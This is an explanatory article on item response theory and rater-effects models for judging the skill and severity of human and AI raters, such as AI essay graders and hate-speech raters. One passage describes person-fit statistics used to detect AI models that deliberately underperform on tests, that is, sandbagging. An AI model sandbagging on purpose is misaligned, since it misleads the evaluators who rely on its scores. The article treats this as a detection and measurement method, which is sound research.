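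Estimation errors don't cancel out when someone uses the estimates to pick particular items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models into two halves, chose the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half, and estimated those items again in the other. On two benchmarks the items kept only 28% and 38% of their original discrimination, because many had been chosen for errors that inflated their first estimates. With suitable priors they kept 68% and 76%. A list of the hardest items, based on a dozen raters' judgments, is likely to be distorted in the same way.

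Repeated verdicts are cheap to collect from AI raters. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of benchmark questions from the answers of 12 language models, each of which attempted a question up to 32 times. They repeated the analysis leaving out one model at a time and concluded that 12 were enough for stable estimates. Repeated attempts remove much of the randomness in each model's answers, but they don't add independent test-takers. A question that happens to suit these 12 models will look easy however often they answer it.

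### How much an item reveals

An item's *information* measures how much it narrows the uncertainty about a rater's ability. It is the square of the rate at which accuracy rises with ability, divided by P(1 − P), the random variation in the verdict. In the Rasch model this reduces to P(1 − P), the quantity in the standard error formula above. A guessing floor of one half lowers it everywhere:

| Item | Rasch model | With a floor of one half |
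|---|---|---|
| Three logits easier than the rater's ability | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| Matched to the rater's ability | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| Two logits harder than the rater's ability | 0.105 | 0.011 |

Very easy items provide little information about skill because nearly every rater gets them right. Without guessing, an item that is too hard is as informative as one that is too easy by the same amount. When raters can guess between two verdicts, the hard item is much less informative, because most correct verdicts on it are luck. A rater two logits below an item's difficulty is right 56% of the time and one with no ability is right 50% of the time, so it takes many items to tell them apart. An item matched to the rater's ability provides nearly four times as much information as one of the easy items in the table, and more than seven times as much as one of the hard ones. The most informative item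 is about half a logit easier than a matched one. The rater gets it right about 81% of the time, and its information is 0.090.

High discrimination increases an item's information when skill matches difficulty, but narrows the range of skill over which the item is useful. With a discrimination (a) of 2 and no guessing, the item's information is 1 when skill equals difficulty, four times the Rasch value. When they differ by three logits, it is only 0.010, less than a quarter of the Rasch value.

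Proficiency tests for fingerprint examiners in the United States illustrate the problem with easy items. Luby and colleagues report that 300 to 500 people typically take a test of 11 or 12 items, most of them fairly easy, and the vast majority score 100%. People who are not fingerprint examiners can also take the tests, and their results are usually indistinguishable from the experts' results. The answers therefore contain almost no information about who is better, and a more elaborate model can't fix this.

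### Why A still ranks above B

One might expect item response theory to favour Rater B, who is much better on the hard items. The Rasch model does not. For a single rater, the logarithm of the probability of the observed verdicts is:

θ × (number correct) − (sum of b over the correct items) − (sum of ln(1 + e^(θ − b)) over all items)

The verdicts affect the estimate of θ only through the number correct. The middle term depends on which items the rater got right, but it does not involve θ, so it does not affect which ability fits best. This makes the total score a *sufficient statistic* for ability. A has 941 correct verdicts and B has 939 on the same 1,000 items, so A gets the higher ability estimate, however difficult the hard items are.

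Under the Rasch model, two raters with the same total on the same items get the same skill estimate, whichever items they got right. If one of them got an extra hard item right, that rater must have got an easier one wrong, and the credit for the surprising success exactly offsets the penalty for the surprising mistake.

Suppose data from many other raters put the difficulty of the 900 easy items at zero logits and that of the 100 hard items at three. A's estimated ability is then 3.61 and B's is 3.57, each with a standard error of about 0.15, so the two are practically tied. At these abilities, the model predicts that either rater will get about 65% of the hard items right, but A got 50% and B got 75%.

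Differences in discrimination can change whether A or B ranks higher. In the two-parameter model, each correct verdict counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. A has 27 more correct verdicts than B on the easy items, and B has 25 more than A on the hard ones. If discrimination is uniform within each group, B overtakes A when the hard items' discrimination is more than 1.08 (27/25) times that of the easy items. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, warns that two systems with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates because their errors fall on items with different discriminations, and that readers who think of ability as accuracy may misinterpret the result.

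A stays ahead if the two groups of items discriminate equally well, or if the easy items discriminate better. The easy items could easily discriminate better, because the model estimates an item's discrimination from how closely success on it tracks ability on the whole set, and nine tenths of this set is easy. If skill on the hard items is largely separate from skill on the easy ones, success on the hard items will track that overall ability only loosely. The model will then give the hard items low discrimination, and B's advantage on them will count for less. An 8% difference in discrimination is also much too small to estimate reliably from a modest number of raters.

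A guessing floor makes it even harder for B to overtake A. A correct verdict on a hard item may be luck, so the three-parameter model gives it less weight. With a floor of one half, a correct verdict on an item whose difficulty matches the rater's skill gets two thirds of the weight it would have without guessing. For B to lead, hard items at that level would need about 1.6 times the discrimination of the easy ones, and even harder items would need more.

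Changing the weights may put B first, but it can't describe how the two raters differ. As Chen and colleagues note, these models predict that a person with higher estimated ability will do better on every item, so one ability per rater can't make A better on the easy items and B better on the hard ones. Each rater would need a separate slope, or separate abilities for the two kinds of item. Under the Rasch model, the gap in difficulty between the easy and hard items should be the same for every rater, but A's accuracies imply a gap of 4.6 logits and B's imply 2.1.

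Researchers check for such conflicts with *person-fit statistics*, which compare the probability of a rater's pattern of verdicts with the value the item response model predicts at that ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one to look for AI models that deliberately underperform. They flagged the AI models with the least probable patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. In human testing, such patterns can be a sign of cheating or carelessness.

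If this check is used to screen raters and looks only for improbable patterns, it could flag the wrong one. With the difficulties assumed above, B's pattern is about 1.9 standard deviations less probable than expected, enough to be flagged at the usual thresholds. A's pattern is about 2.5 standard deviations *more* probable than expected, because A's mistakes are so heavily concentrated on the hard items. The check would flag B but not A, even though A departs further from the model.

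## How do rater-effects models separate severity, consistency and accuracy?

Many raters give marks instead of right-or-wrong verdicts. An examiner may mark an essay from 1 to 6, and an AI rater may score a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Such work often has no reference label, and a low mark can mean either that the work is weak or that the rater is strict. *Rater-effects models* separate the two by comparing different raters' marks for the same work. They estimate the quality of each piece of work together with each rater's habits. The best-known habit is *severity*, a tendency to give lower marks than other raters do for the same work.

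### The many-facet Rasch model

John Michael Linacre extended the Rasch model to raters in 1989. His *many-facet Rasch model* places the work, the raters and the marking criteria on one logit scale. If P_k is the probability that a piece of work receives mark k, then:

ln(P_k / P_k−1) = θ − ρ − δ − τ_k

Here θ is the quality of the work, ρ is the rater's severity, and δ is the difficulty of the criterion. For example, high marks may be harder to earn for factual accuracy than for fluency. The *threshold* τ_k is the difficulty of moving from mark k − 1 to mark k. Raising severity by one logit lowers the marks as much as reducing quality by one logit.

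Suppose that two raters mark essays from 1 to 4 on a single criterion of difficulty zero, with thresholds at −2, 0 and 2. The lenient rater has a severity of −1 and the severe rater a severity of 1. For an essay of quality 1, the lenient rater's log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 1 + 1 − 2, or 0, so the two marks are equally likely. The severe rater's are 1 − 1 − 2, or −2, which makes a 4 about one seventh as likely as a 3. Doing the same for every threshold gives the average marks:

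| | Lenient rater | Severe rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger essay (quality 1) | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Weaker essay (quality −1) | 2.5 | 1.6 |

If only the severe rater marks the stronger essay and only the lenient rater marks the weaker one, both essays average 2.5 and look equally good. The model can correct this if both raters also marked some of the same essays. Their log-odds differ by two logits on any shared essay, whatever its quality, so the model can estimate the gap in severity from the shared essays and apply it to those that only one rater marked.

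As with raters who judged different batches, the correction depends on overlap between the items that raters mark. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) gives three to five raters per item as an example of a suitable design, but warns that this is not enough if one group of raters marks items that nobody else marks.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to marks that OpenAI had collected for summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources on four criteria, using a scale from 1 to 7. The sources were mostly language models, along with people and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences. T5 had the highest raw average among the language models, followed by one that had learned from summaries of the same kind of article. After the researchers adjusted for rater effects,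 two models trained with human feedback ranked first, ahead of T5 and the summaries written by people. Severe raters had given one of these two models many of its marks.

It isn't clear that the new ranking is better. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each source because they could not estimate one model for all the sources together. Each fit has its own zero, so the comparison is fair only if those zeros are equivalent. Many summaries also had marks from only one rater. The researchers call their results a proof of concept, which seems right. The results show that adjusting for raters can change which system looks best, but the study had no independent measure of quality to confirm the change.

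### Severity is not error

In the example above, the lenient and the severe rater put the two essays in the same order, so anyone who needs only a ranking could use either of them. A rater's severity doesn't show how accurately they order work, because a severe rater can order every piece correctly and a rater of average severity can be guessing.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found both patterns in an audit of 12 AI raters. Each rater marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, scoring every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the 12 also marked 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses before collecting the data, although no outside party has confirmed the date of the protocol.

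| Marks for the Brazilian essays | Average difference from the human marks | Correlation with the human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

Sonnet 4.6, the most severe rater, ranked the essays slightly more like people did than Llama 3.3, the most lenient. Opus 4.6 and Nova Lite were almost equally severe, yet of the 12 raters they had the highest and lowest correlations with human marks. Correlation would not reveal the 219-point gap between the most lenient and most severe raters, because subtracting the same number of points from all of a rater's marks does not change the correlation.

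Severity still matters when essays are marked against a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of essays passed on the human marks but failed on Nova Lite's. Sunkavalli then estimated Nova Lite's average severity from 100 essays and subtracted it from the other marks. After this correction, only 10% of all essays wrongly failed, but 16% wrongly passed. Severity in the ordinary sense can't explain these remaining errors, which affected about a quarter of the results.

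The human marks are an imperfect standard because they came from websites that corrected practice essays and published one set of marks per essay, without identifying the raters. The English essays, by contrast, had marks from two trained raters, whose averages differed by about 1% of the scale. The AI raters' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. On two of the four English sets, the AI raters were also relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. On another set the pattern was reversed, so a single correction for severity would not be enough for any of these three sets.

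Raters A and B each call half of the 1,000 sentences accurate, so a many-facet model of their verdicts would give them the same severity. The severity estimates would not distinguish them, even though A guesses on the hard sentences and B gets three quarters of them right.

### Finding raters who mark erratically

The model predicts an average mark for each rater on each piece of work, and a variance around it. The *residual* is the difference between the actual mark and the predicted one. Researchers look for erratic raters with two summaries of the residuals:

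infit = (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of predicted variances)

outfit = average of (squared residual / predicted variance)

Infit and outfit both have an expected value of about 1. Values above 1 mean that a rater's marks are more erratic than the model predicts, and values below 1 mean that they are too predictable. Outfit is more sensitive to a single unexpected mark on a piece of work that should have been easy to rate. If the severe rater gives the weaker essay a 4, the squared residual is 15 times the predicted variance. If the rater's other 19 marks are as expected, this mark would raise outfit to about 1.7 and infit to about 1.6.

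These statistics can identify a rater who is guessing even when their severity looks normal. Suppose a rater picks marks from 1 to 4 at random for equal numbers of stronger and weaker essays. The average mark is 2.5, which is what the model predicts for a rater with a severity of zero. But infit and outfit are both about 3.2, and analysts often investigate values above 1.5.

Fit statistics are much less useful for finding a rater who guesses only on hard items. If the same rater marked nine tenths of the essays as the model predicts and the rest at random, infit would be about 1.2, which few analysts would question. A rater who makes the same mistakes as everyone else can also fit the model very well, because the model estimates essay quality from the raters' own marks.

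Very low infit values can also indicate a problem. In Sunkavalli's audit, infit ranged from 0.11 to 0.78. Each AI rater had given an essay five marks in a single response, and those marks were more alike than the model predicts. Sunkavalli therefore treated the model as a description of the data and checked the severity estimates against simple averages.

### Reliable differences

*Separation reliability* measures how much of the variation in a set of estimates reflects real differences instead of estimation error. It is the variance of the estimates minus their average squared standard error, divided by the variance of the estimates. If the quality estimates for a set of essays have a standard deviation of 1 logit and each has a standard error of 0.5 logits, the separation reliability is (1 − 0.25) / 1, or 0.75.

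A high value for the work is good because it means the marks distinguish good work from bad. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* uses this value to check that the estimates distinguish between summaries. A high value for the *raters* means that they really differ in severity, so the mark a piece of work gets depends partly on who marks it.

A rater can also be reliable without being accurate. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tested seven AI raters on text and images. The researchers gave each rater four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. They fitted a *graded response model*, which models the probability of receiving at least a given mark instead of the odds between neighbouring marks. They used a single estimate of each item's quality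 across all four versions.

The researchers calculated a reliability similar to separation reliability and accepted values above 0.7. They also measured how much the spread of quality among items with the same mark changed between versions, and accepted a coefficient of variation of up to 0.1. No rater met both standards on every criterion. For the fluency of summaries, the coefficient was 0.06 for GPT-4o but 0.60 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

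On the image tasks, reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but the correlation between the AI raters' marks and people's was close to zero. The AI raters apparently marked the images consistently, but on a basis that had little to do with what people saw in them. The high reliability is less surprising than it may seem, because the model treats the four versions as separate evidence even though they all came from the same rater.

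The choice of scale also affects reliability. When the researchers switched from a three-point to a five-point scale for rating conversations on three criteria, reliability rose from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95. A seven-point scale didn't consistently raise it further. A finer scale can record more of the distinctions a rater makes, but those distinctions may still be wrong.

### Central tendency and thresholds out of order

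A rater shows *central tendency* when their marks cluster in the middle of the scale. Versions of the many-facet model that give each rater separate thresholds can detect this, because such a rater's thresholds are far apart. For a rater with a severity of zero, moving the thresholds from −2, 0 and 2 to −4, 0 and 4 lowers the stronger essay's chance of getting a 4 from about 21% to 3.5%. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured central tendency by the standard deviation of each rater's thresholds. One of their 15 raters stood out as both severe and reluctant to use the ends of the scale, though many of the estimates came from small samples.

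Thresholds can also come out in the wrong order. If moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" is easier than moving from "neutral" to "agree", then "agree" is not the most likely answer at any level of quality, and the scale has fewer useful steps than it appears to. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found this among nine AI raters who judged up to 5,990 social media comments with a hate speech questionnaire. The thresholds were badly disordered for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Yet Krippendorff's alpha for the violence question was 0.758, which many researchers would consider good, so the AI raters agreed with each other while using the scale in a way its designers had not intended. Human raters had caused similar trouble on the genocide question, and the designers had reduced its five answers to two.

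### Halo

*Halo* occurs when a rater's overall impression of a piece of work influences the marks for separate criteria. An examiner who likes an essay's argument may also give it too much credit for grammar. Good writers tend to be good at several things, so marks for different criteria can correlate without halo, and researchers look for correlations among the residuals instead.

Halo estimates depend heavily on study design and analysis. Sunkavalli first compared AI raters on the Brazilian essays with trained human raters on English ones, and the AI raters seemed to show more halo on average. When the AI raters and two human raters marked the same English essays on the same criteria, no AI rater showed more halo than the human rater with the higher level. The human raters' residual correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when they were analysed without the AI raters, and from 0.36 to 0.59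 when both groups were analysed together. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether AI raters show more halo than people, and comparisons of halo between studies seem unreliable.

A fairly simple remedy for AI raters is to request the mark for each criterion separately. When Sunkavalli did this, the typical residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six raters tested improved.

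### Drift

*Drift* is a change in a rater's severity or consistency over time. A person may tire or become stricter over a long session, and an AI rater may change when its developer updates the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed in all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 from one year to the next, its marks would have fallen sharply even if the students wrote equally well.

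Agreement with the human marks changed clearly along with severity in four of the five pairs. Sunkavalli had expected agreement to stay the same, which would have made drift hard to notice. Having both versions mark the same 20 essays would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

### Raters who are stricter on some items than on others

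A model with a single severity per rater treats each rater as equally strict about everything. Adding an *interaction* term lets severity vary with the criterion, some feature of the work, or the individual item.

Sachdeva and Boudol used interaction terms to look for bias. They took the scores of comments and the difficulty of questions from a large earlier study with 11,143 human raters, and estimated the AI raters' severity on that scale. High marks on this questionnaire mean more hatred, so a severe rater is slow to call a comment hateful. All nine AI raters were less severe than the median human rater. But they were more severe than their own average on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, and less severe on the general question of whether a comment was hate speech. The AI raters seem to have read the questions about extreme content literally and applied the general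 label broadly.

The raters' judgments also depended on the target of a comment. The researchers estimated 126 interactions between the nine raters and 14 target groups, and 82 were statistically significant. All nine raters were more likely than usual to see hatred in comments about Muslims, and most were less likely than usual to see it in comments about gay people. Question order also affected the four models with the lowest scores on a general index of capability. Reversing the order lowered these models' odds of choosing the next more hateful answer by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

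These results show where AI raters differ from the human scale, but not which marks are right. The human marks may also be biased, and a model that treats the human scale as fixed will attribute any difference to the AI.

The *rater-by-item interaction* is the most relevant interaction for measuring skill on hard items, because a rater who misjudges particular items will depart from the expected marks on those items and not on others. The analysis can distinguish such a misjudgement from a momentary slip only if each rater marks the same item more than once. A rater who gives the same essay three unexpectedly high marks has a settled view of it, though that view may be correct.

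### Letting raters differ in consistency

The basic many-facet model assumes that all raters are equally consistent. *Generalized many-facet models* drop this assumption by giving each rater a discrimination, a:

ln(P_k / P_k−1) = a × (θ − ρ − δ − τ_k)

With a discrimination of 1 and a severity of zero, a rater gives the stronger essay an average mark of about 3.0 and the weaker essay about 2.0. With a discrimination of 0.25, the averages are about 2.75 and 2.25, although the rater's severity is still zero. As discrimination approaches zero, all four marks become equally likely for any essay, so the discrimination parameter now captures guessing separately from severity.

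*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) separates two ways a rater can be inconsistent. A rater may have low discrimination, or may vary in severity from one person's work to the next, so that they are harsh on one student across all criteria and generous to another of equal ability. The model can also include the order in which a rater sees the work. A rater may become stricter just after marking a very good essay, or may discriminate better after a warm-up and worse when tired.

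For a panel of about five raters, Mignemi and colleagues recommend setting a separate prior for each rater, because five people are too few to show how raters in general vary.

The model estimates quality from the raters' marks, so a rater with high discrimination closely tracks whatever the raters have in common, which may not be accuracy. If most of them reward long answers, the estimated quality will partly reflect length, and a rater who ignores length and checks the facts will appear inconsistent. Analysts can avoid this by fixing the quality of some items from an outside source, provided that source is accurate.

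### When repeated marks are not independent evidence

Suppose ten raters mark a student's only essay. They may establish very precisely how good the essay is, but the student might have written a better or worse one on another day. The many-facet model treats each mark as independent evidence of the student's ability, so its estimate can look as precise as if the student had written ten essays.

Treating several raters' marks on the same essay as independent understates the error in measuring a student's ability. Suppose, for simplicity, that the quality of a student's essays varies around their ability with a variance of 1, and that each mark varies around the essay's quality with a variance of 1. If ten raters each mark a different essay, the average mark has an error variance of (1 + 1) / 10, or 0.2. If all ten mark the same essay, the error variance is 1 + 1/10, or 1.1, but an analysis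 that treats the marks as independent would still give 0.2.

The *hierarchical rater model* solves this by adding an *ideal mark* for each essay. *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) developed the model from earlier work by Patz. The student's ability determines the probability of each possible ideal mark, and the raters then try to report the ideal mark, with some error. Extra raters can make the ideal mark more certain, but they can't remove the uncertainty about how well one essay represents the student.

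The same distinction applies to tests of AI systems. Ten independent raters provide ten pieces of evidence about a single answer, but judging the system that wrote it also requires ratings of its other answers.

The hierarchical model also separates severity from consistency. For an ideal mark ξ, the probability that a rater gives mark k is proportional to:

exp(−(k − ξ − φ)² / 2ψ²)

Here φ is how far the rater's marks are shifted (negative if the rater is severe), and ψ is how widely they scatter. Suppose an essay's ideal mark is 3 on a scale from 1 to 4. A severe but consistent rater, with a φ of −1 and a ψ of 0.5, gives it a 2 about 79% of the time and a 3 only 11% of the time. An erratic rater, with a φ of 0 and a ψ of 2, gives it a 3 about 30% of the time, and so has higher raw agreement with the ideal mark. But adding one mark to everything the severe rater gives would make that rater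 right on 79% of such essays, while no simple correction can fix the erratic rater's marks.

The ideal mark isn't necessarily correct, because the model infers it from the raters' marks unless researchers supply it. In *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, Linacre suggested including every possible mark in the estimation, along with the probability that it is the ideal one, instead of using a single idealized mark. This would better account for the uncertainty.

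### Signal-detection models

Psychologists have long used *signal detection theory* to measure separately how well people distinguish two kinds of item and how readily they report one of them. In this theory, each item produces an impression of some strength, and the rater gives a verdict by comparing that strength with a personal cut-off. The cut-off determines severity, while *sensitivity* is the distance between the average impression strengths for the two kinds of item, measured in standard deviations.

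Suppose that half of a set of sentences are inaccurate, and that three raters flag the ones they think are wrong:

| | Inaccurate sentences flagged | Accurate sentences flagged | Sensitivity | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced rater | 84% | 16% | 2 | 84% |
| Lenient rater | 50% | 2% | 2 | 74% |
| Guessing rater | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The balanced and lenient raters can tell the sentences apart equally well, but the lenient rater needs a stronger impression before flagging one. Moving the lenient rater's cut-off would make that rater as accurate as the balanced one. The guessing rater flags as many sentences as the balanced rater, so the two have the same severity, but moving the guessing rater's cut-off would not improve accuracy.

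DeCarlo, Kim and Johnson combined this idea with the hierarchical rater model in 2011. In their model, the ideal mark replaces the true category, and each rater has a sensitivity and a set of cut-offs between marks. Sensitivity comes closer to measuring accuracy than severity or fit does, though the ideal mark still has to be right. Patterson's *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items* (2013) used the model to simulate exams in which students choose their questions.

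One sensitivity value per rater may also not be enough. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) describes a study in which raters marked essays on four topics. Overall, they were most capable on the essays about family and least capable on those about sport, but individual raters differed in which topics they judged best.

### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory* treats the marks as numbers and divides their total variance among its sources. Sunkavalli's 12 AI raters marked every Brazilian essay three times, which makes the division fairly straightforward:

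| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essays answering the same question | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Exam questions | 836 | 3.5% |
| Raters' severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Rater-by-question interaction | 245 | 1.0% |
| Rater-by-essay interaction | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeated marks by the same rater | 1,877 | 7.8% |

Researchers use such figures to predict how reliable other designs would be. A single mark from a randomly chosen rater in this group has an error variance of 9,641 (the sum of the last four rows), or a standard error of about 98 points. Averaging ten marks from the same rater reduces only the variance in the last row, so the standard error is still about 89 points. Averaging one mark from each of ten different raters reduces the variance in all four rows and lowers the standard error to about 31 points.

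This is a convenient way to plan a study, and it shows why repeated marks from one AI rater add so little. But it gives one variance for all the raters, so unlike a many-facet model, it can't identify which rater is severe or erratic. It also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4.

Researchers can combine the approaches. Glas, Jorgensen and ten Hove (2024), in *Reducing Attenuation Bias in Regression Analyses Involving Rating Scale Data*, use an item response model to place the marks on a continuous scale, then divide the variance on that scale. *Hierarchical Generalized Linear Models for the Analysis of Judge Ratings* shows that the many-facet model is a kind of multilevel regression, which researchers can extend by treating raters' effects as random.

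Generalizability theory also can't detect an error that all the raters share. The standard error of 31 points describes how far the average of ten raters is likely to be from the average of many such raters. Sunkavalli's 12 raters as a group marked the essays 88 points lower than people did, and adding more raters of the same kind would not remove that difference.

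## How can difficulty be established without circular reasoning?

Raters A and B judged 1,000 items already sorted into 900 easy and 100 hard. An organisation with real items has to do the sorting itself. It could call an item hard because the raters it is testing got it wrong, because other raters did, or because experts found it difficult or disagreed about it. It could also rely on a rater's own sense of difficulty, or on features of the item such as its length. These methods often identify different items as hard. Using the tested raters' errors is the most convenient method because their verdicts are already in the table, but it uses the same mistakes both to label items hard and to show that raters do badly on hard items.

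### Sorting items by the tested raters' own errors

Suppose that five raters are each right 80% of the time, that all the items are equally difficult, and that the raters' mistakes are independent. Luck alone then decides how many mistakes fall on the same item. If a researcher sorts the items by the number of mistakes, the results look like this:

| Raters who were wrong | Share of items | Accuracy on these items |
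|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 100% |
| One | 41% | 80% |
| Two or more | 26% | 55% |

Accuracy seems to fall by 45 points, although no item is harder than another. Five new raters of the same skill would judge 80% of the items in the bottom row correctly.

Fitting an item response model to the same verdicts does not remove the problem. Sun and colleagues argue that an item's failure rate is a poor measure of difficulty because it does not account for how capable the models that failed were. That matters when different raters judge different items. But when every rater judges every item, the Rasch model ranks the items exactly by their number of errors, including those due to luck. A researcher can at least check whether the error counts vary more than they would by luck alone, which they would not in this example.

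Psychologists ran into a similar problem when they studied confidence. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, examined the "hard-easy effect", the finding that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Researchers usually calculated overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of correct answers, and used the same share to measure difficulty. If people's true accuracy and confidence are both 75% on several groups of questions, but bad luck lowers their score on one group to 70%, that group looks harder than the others and people look 5 points overconfident on it.

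In 17 sets of results from Juslin and colleagues' laboratory, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for every extra point of accuracy. Some of this fall is built into the measure, because overconfidence is calculated as confidence minus accuracy. Juslin and colleagues corrected for this overlap and for a second artefact: at the ends of the scale, errors in reported confidence can go only one way. The slope then shrank to 0.20, with a margin of error of 0.27, so there may have been no remaining effect.

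Circular sorting can also hide a real difference between raters. Suppose the organisation doesn't know which of its 1,000 items are hard, so it sets aside every item that A or B got wrong. If their mistakes are independent within the easy group and within the hard group, it will set aside about 107 items, of which 45 are easy. A is right on 48 of the 107 and B on 46, so they look equally poor, and B's 25-point lead on the hard items doesn't show. The gap between their totals must stay at two, as in the full sample, because both raters were right on every item that wasn't set aside.

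### Taking difficulty from other raters

The simplest remedy is to have a separate panel judge the items and to measure difficulty by the panel's errors. Suppose that five other raters are each right on 97% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones, and that the organisation calls an item hard if at least two of them get it wrong. This rule selects about 74 items, of which 8 are actually easy.

| Items that the organisation calls hard | Rater A | Rater B |
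|---|---|---|
| The 100 items that really are hard | 50% | 75% |
| The 107 items that A or B got wrong | 45% | 43% |
| The 74 items that at least two of five other raters got wrong | 55% | 77% |

The panel misses about a third of the hard items, but the accuracies measured on the items it selects are close to the true ones. The missed items don't bias these accuracies as long as A and B would have done as well on them as on the hard items the panel found.

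If there is no separate panel, the organisation can leave out the rater it is testing and define difficulty by the errors of the rest. In the example with five equally skilled raters, this restores the correct result of 80% in every group. But each rater then has a slightly different set of hard items, and with few raters the sets can be very different. If A and B are the only raters, A is tested on the 61 items that B got wrong, and B on the 59 that A got wrong. A scores 79% and B scores 78%, but they look equally good because 36 of A's 61 items are easy, compared with only 9 of B's 59. To compare two candidates, it is better to leave both out when defining difficulty and test them on the same items.

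Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) applied the separate-panel method on a large scale in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of questions in six datasets, drawing on published results from more than 4,300 language models for each dataset, and divided the questions into ten bins by difficulty. They then tested Qwen3 models, which had not contributed to the estimates. Accuracy still fell consistently from the easiest bin to the hardest, and the Qwen3 models' own lucky or unlucky answers can't have caused this.

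A panel's errors show what is hard for that panel, though, and other raters may find the same items easier. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests whether AI models can find errors that researchers inserted into medical reasoning. To build a hard subset of 700 items from the full 6,500, the researchers required, among other things, that GPT-4o-mini had failed the original medical question in all eight attempts, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Yet nine other models scored only 1.5 points lower on the hard subset on average, and one did not score lower at all. This may be partly because GPT-4o-mini had to answer the question, while the nine models had to check somebody else's answer, which isn't necessarily hard even when the question is.

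Measured difficulty also depends on how strong the panel's models are. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes tests of an algorithm that uses a language model to filter out easy items. On two datasets, stronger models left fewer items that still counted as challenging, but on two others there was no consistent pattern. Sun and colleagues dealt with this by ranking models by overall capability, dividing the ranking into intervals and taking one model from each, with a few extra from the top and bottom. Such a panel can distinguish items across a wide range of difficulty, whereas very strong models alone would get most of them right.

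Using a separate panel also does little to remove the circularity if its members make the same mistakes as the tested rater. If five models from one developer define the hard items, a sixth model from that developer will probably do worse on them than an equally skilled rater from elsewhere.

### Seventeen AI models grade short answers

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, tested 17 language models as raters of students' answers to science questions. Each model received a question, a reference answer and a student's answer, and labelled the student's answer as correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant or outside the subject. Experts supplied the reference labels. The answers came from two datasets, SciEntsBank, which covers a broad range of science topics, and Beetle, which covers basic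 electricity and electronics.

The researchers scored each label as right or wrong and fitted a *testlet model*, where a testlet is a group of items that belong together, here the answers to one question. If P is the probability that a model chooses the right label, then:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b + u

As in the Rasch model, θ is the rater's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The extra term u lets a rater do better or worse on the answers to one question than its overall ability suggests, so one misunderstood question doesn't count as many separate mistakes.

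Cong and colleagues then sorted the answers by estimated difficulty into five bins and calculated each model's accuracy in each bin. Five of the models did as follows on SciEntsBank:

| | All answers | Hardest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 54.6% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.8% | 4.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 49.9% | 5.8% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 44.6% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.9% | 2.1% |

OpenChat-3.5 trails Qwen3.5-9B by six points overall but is right nearly four times as often on the hardest fifth of items. On Beetle, OpenChat-3.5 had the highest overall accuracy of the 17 models and was 12.9% accurate on the hardest fifth.

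The 17 models that Cong and colleagues compared also supplied the difficulty estimates, so grouping the answers by those estimates causes part of the decline in accuracy. On SciEntsBank, the models averaged 40% accuracy. If all the answers had been equally difficult and the models' mistakes independent, accuracy would still have been about 24% on the fifth with the most mistakes and about 57% on the fifth with the fewest. The real decline is steeper. The five models in the table average 48% overall and 9% on the hardest fifth, so the answers must differ in how hard they are for these models.

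To test the stability of the difficulty estimates, Cong and colleagues repeatedly split the 17 models into two random halves and estimated the difficulties from each half. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.79 on both datasets. A standard formula for the effect of doubling a panel, 2r / (1 + r), gives about 0.88 for all 17 models, which implies that about 12% of the variation in estimated difficulty is noise. The fall from a model's overall accuracy to its accuracy on the hardest fifth is probably exaggerated by a similar proportion. A rough correction would raise the five models' average accuracy on the hardest fifth from 9% to about 13%, still far below their overall accuracy.

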